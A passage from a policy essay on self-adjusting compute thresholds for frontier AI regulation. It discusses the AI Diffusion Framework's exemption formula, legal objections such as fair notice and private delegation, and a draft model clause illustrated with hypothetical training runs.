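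Suppose a company published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match. The threshold would rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 without anyone having to amend the rule, and Cedar, the hypothetical model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would no longer need a licence. Dogwood and Elm, at 6 × 10^26 and 10^27, would still need one. If published methods became six times as efficient over the next year, matching the same open model would take only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the threshold would stay at 3 × 10^26. It would rise again only if somebody published a model that took more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match even with the new methods.

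The formula had a flaw that became clear as open models improved. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored about the same as Grok 4. If Moonshot's methods count as published, matching Kimi K2.5 takes no more compute than that, which is far too little to raise the threshold above 10^26 FLOP. A closed model of Grok 4's size would still have needed a licence, even though anyone could download an equally capable model. Comparing the two models' benchmark scores directly would have avoided this problem.

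The Framework contained a second self-adjusting threshold. A developer did not need a licence to further train an open model and keep the result private, as long as the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number in the exemption, whichever was higher. BIS's explanation, printed with the rule, gives 2 × 10^25 instead, and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives 10^25 or 10%. Companies would struggle even more with a number they had to calculate, since specialists gave different figures for one printed in the rule.

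An exporter could rely on guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to classify its model. The reference model was also public, so anyone could test it. The offset rule lacks this advantage because its reference is usually a closed model whose training compute is secret.

Any company in the world could raise the threshold by publishing a better model. An American developer might have done so to free its own closed model from the licence requirement, but it would have had to give its competitors a model about as good.

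Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Framework, which it said would have stifled American innovation (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS would not enforce the rule while it completed the rescission and worked on a replacement, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The exemption was therefore never tested in practice. Even a test would have been a limited guide to ordinary safety law, because American export-control law lets BIS issue rules without first asking for public comment.

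### Legal objections to a formula

#### Fair notice

A law has to state its requirements clearly enough for people to obey them. If the threshold fell during training and left a company's model above it, the company could fairly complain that it had no warning. The offset rule mostly avoids this problem because a new record can only raise the threshold. If the threshold does fall, because of a rolling maximum or a corrected overestimate, fixing a model's status on the day training starts still protects the developer.

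A formula that developers must work out for themselves is harder to defend. Under the May 2024 version of SB 1047, a developer would have had to compare its model with one trained in 2024 using more than 10^26 operations, but Heim and Koessler found that no company had officially reported such a model as of that July. The White House's more recent plan for reviewing models before release is even vaguer. It covers closed "state-of-the-art" models, but Tech Brew reported in August 2026 that the term's meaning was unclear and that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework. A safety law can avoid this problem by requiring the regulator to publish a number and basing every duty on that number instead of the formula. Developers then have as much certainty as they would under a fixed threshold.

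#### A private company's run sets the law

Under the offset rule, a decision by one company changes the legal duties of its competitors. American courts have long been suspicious of this. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners, fix working hours for the rest of the industry. But three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace*, it upheld a law that required government inspection at a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it. Congress had written that rule itself and made only its application depend on the vote.

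The offset rule is closer to the tobacco law. The legislature chooses the factor of ten and the duties, and the largest run only supplies a measurement. The company with the largest run can't impose duties on anyone by training a larger model, whereas the coal producers could bind competitors who disagreed. The objection would be stronger if a company could choose what to report without an audit. It would also be stronger if the threshold were a cap on training, because one company's decisions would then determine how large a model anyone else could legally train.

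Telephone regulation offers a better precedent. American telephone companies pay a percentage of certain revenues into a fund that subsidises service in poor and rural areas, and the Federal Communications Commission recalculates the percentage every quarter. A private non-profit company prepares the projections, partly from the telephone companies' own revenue figures, but the Commission makes the final decision. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A compute regulator that audited the figures and approved the final number would be in a similar legal position.

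#### Evidence that a developer can't see

Suppose the regulator estimates the largest training run at 10^27 FLOP when it is really 2 × 10^27. The threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run, is then published as 10^26 instead of 2 × 10^26, and a developer with a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP has duties it should not have. The developer can't prove the mistake without seeing a competitor's confidential report.

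To protect trade secrets, a judge can read the report in private, or let the developer's lawyers and an outside expert see it on condition that they don't tell their client. These methods protect the leader fairly well but are slow, and a case could easily outlast the threshold in dispute. An independent audit before publication would prevent more errors than a lawsuit afterwards. The auditors would need a common method, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute when it was published, so the law or the regulator would have to set one.

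### A model clause

The following draft uses the standard factor of ten. "The Agency" is the regulator, and "the Secretary" is the minister or cabinet member responsible for it.

1. A developer has the duties in this Act for any general-purpose model whose training compute reaches the threshold in force on the day training starts.
2. Developers shall report every completed run of 10^25 FLOP or more to the Agency within 30 days, with an independent auditor's certificate. The Agency shall set the method of counting and keep the reports confidential.
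3. The reference run is the largest certified run that a developer completed in the 24 months before November 1 and used for a general-purpose model it has released. A run that modifies an earlier model qualifies only if the new training used more than a third of the original's compute.
4. Each year, the Agency shall divide the reference run by ten and limit the result to five times the previous year's result before rounding. It shall then round down to a whole or half order of magnitude to obtain the threshold.
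5. The Agency shall publish the threshold by December 1. An increase takes effect on January 1 and a decrease on July 1.
6. The first threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Each threshold stays in force until a new one takes effect.
7. The Secretary may stop an increase for up to 12 months at a time by publishing evidence that models between the old and new thresholds pose a catastrophic risk. A court may review that evidence.

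With Elm as the reference run, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. If another developer then completes and releases Fir, a 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP model, before November, the Agency calculates a threshold of 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP but publishes one of 3.2 × 10^26. From January 1, a developer can start training a model of Cedar's size without special duties. Those duties still apply to Cedar's developer, because Cedar's status depends on the day its training started. A legislature could add an expiry date if it wanted old models to stop being covered.

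Only certified training runs for released models can raise the threshold. Outside estimates don't count, because one that is too high could exempt many models, and a court would have trouble checking it. A foreign developer's run counts if the developer files a certified report. Developers still have duties under paragraph 1 for unreleased models, but those models can't raise the threshold, so no company can exempt others with a model that nobody outside has seen. If the largest run in the world is secret, or is foreign and uncertified, the threshold will be less than a tenth of that run's compute, and the law will cover some models it would otherwise exempt.

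The Framework, by contrast, required developers to add another model's training compute to their own model's total if more than a tenth of the training used data from that one unpublished model. This is a sensible way to stop a company from avoiding duties through distillation, but it would let a small student model set a compute record. The Agency could count the teacher's compute when deciding whether a model is covered, but not when choosing the reference run.

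All developers face the same threshold. Excluding each company's own runs when calculating its threshold would make manipulation harder, but the company with the largest run would then need a separate, lower threshold. Publishing that threshold would reveal roughly how large the second-largest run was, and telling only that company would make the law partly secret.

Publishing the threshold once a year keeps the work manageable, and doing so in November leaves the Agency a month to check the largest reports. The Agency does not publish the reference run, and rounding the threshold hides the leader's exact compute. Competitors learn even less in a year when the fivefold limit applies.

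The model clause requires seven months' notice before the threshold decreases but only one month's before it increases, because developers need time to prepare for new duties but not for the removal of old ones. Similarly, a new US federal rule normally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, but a rule that relieves a restriction can take effect sooner. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay applies only to increases, since the bill allows no decreases. A long delay before an increase also gives developers a reason to postpone training. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in December could avoid the duties by waiting a few weeks under the model clause, but might have to wait half a year under the bill.

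The Secretary can stop an increase but can't suspend the duties or raise the threshold early, which is the reverse of the power in the FRONTIER Act. If the Secretary could raise the threshold at will, companies just above it would constantly ask for an increase. To stop an increase, the Secretary has to explain in public why a group of models is dangerous. For example, if tests showed that models of Cedar's size could help make a virus, the Secretary could keep the threshold at 10^26 FLOP instead of letting it rise to 3.2 × 10^26. Renewing the stop each year while the evidence held up would turn the offset rule into a fixed floor.

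The power to stop the threshold from rising does not help with a dangerous model that is already below it, as Kimi K2.5 would be. To cover such a model, a legislature would have to add something like the European Commission's power to designate individual models.
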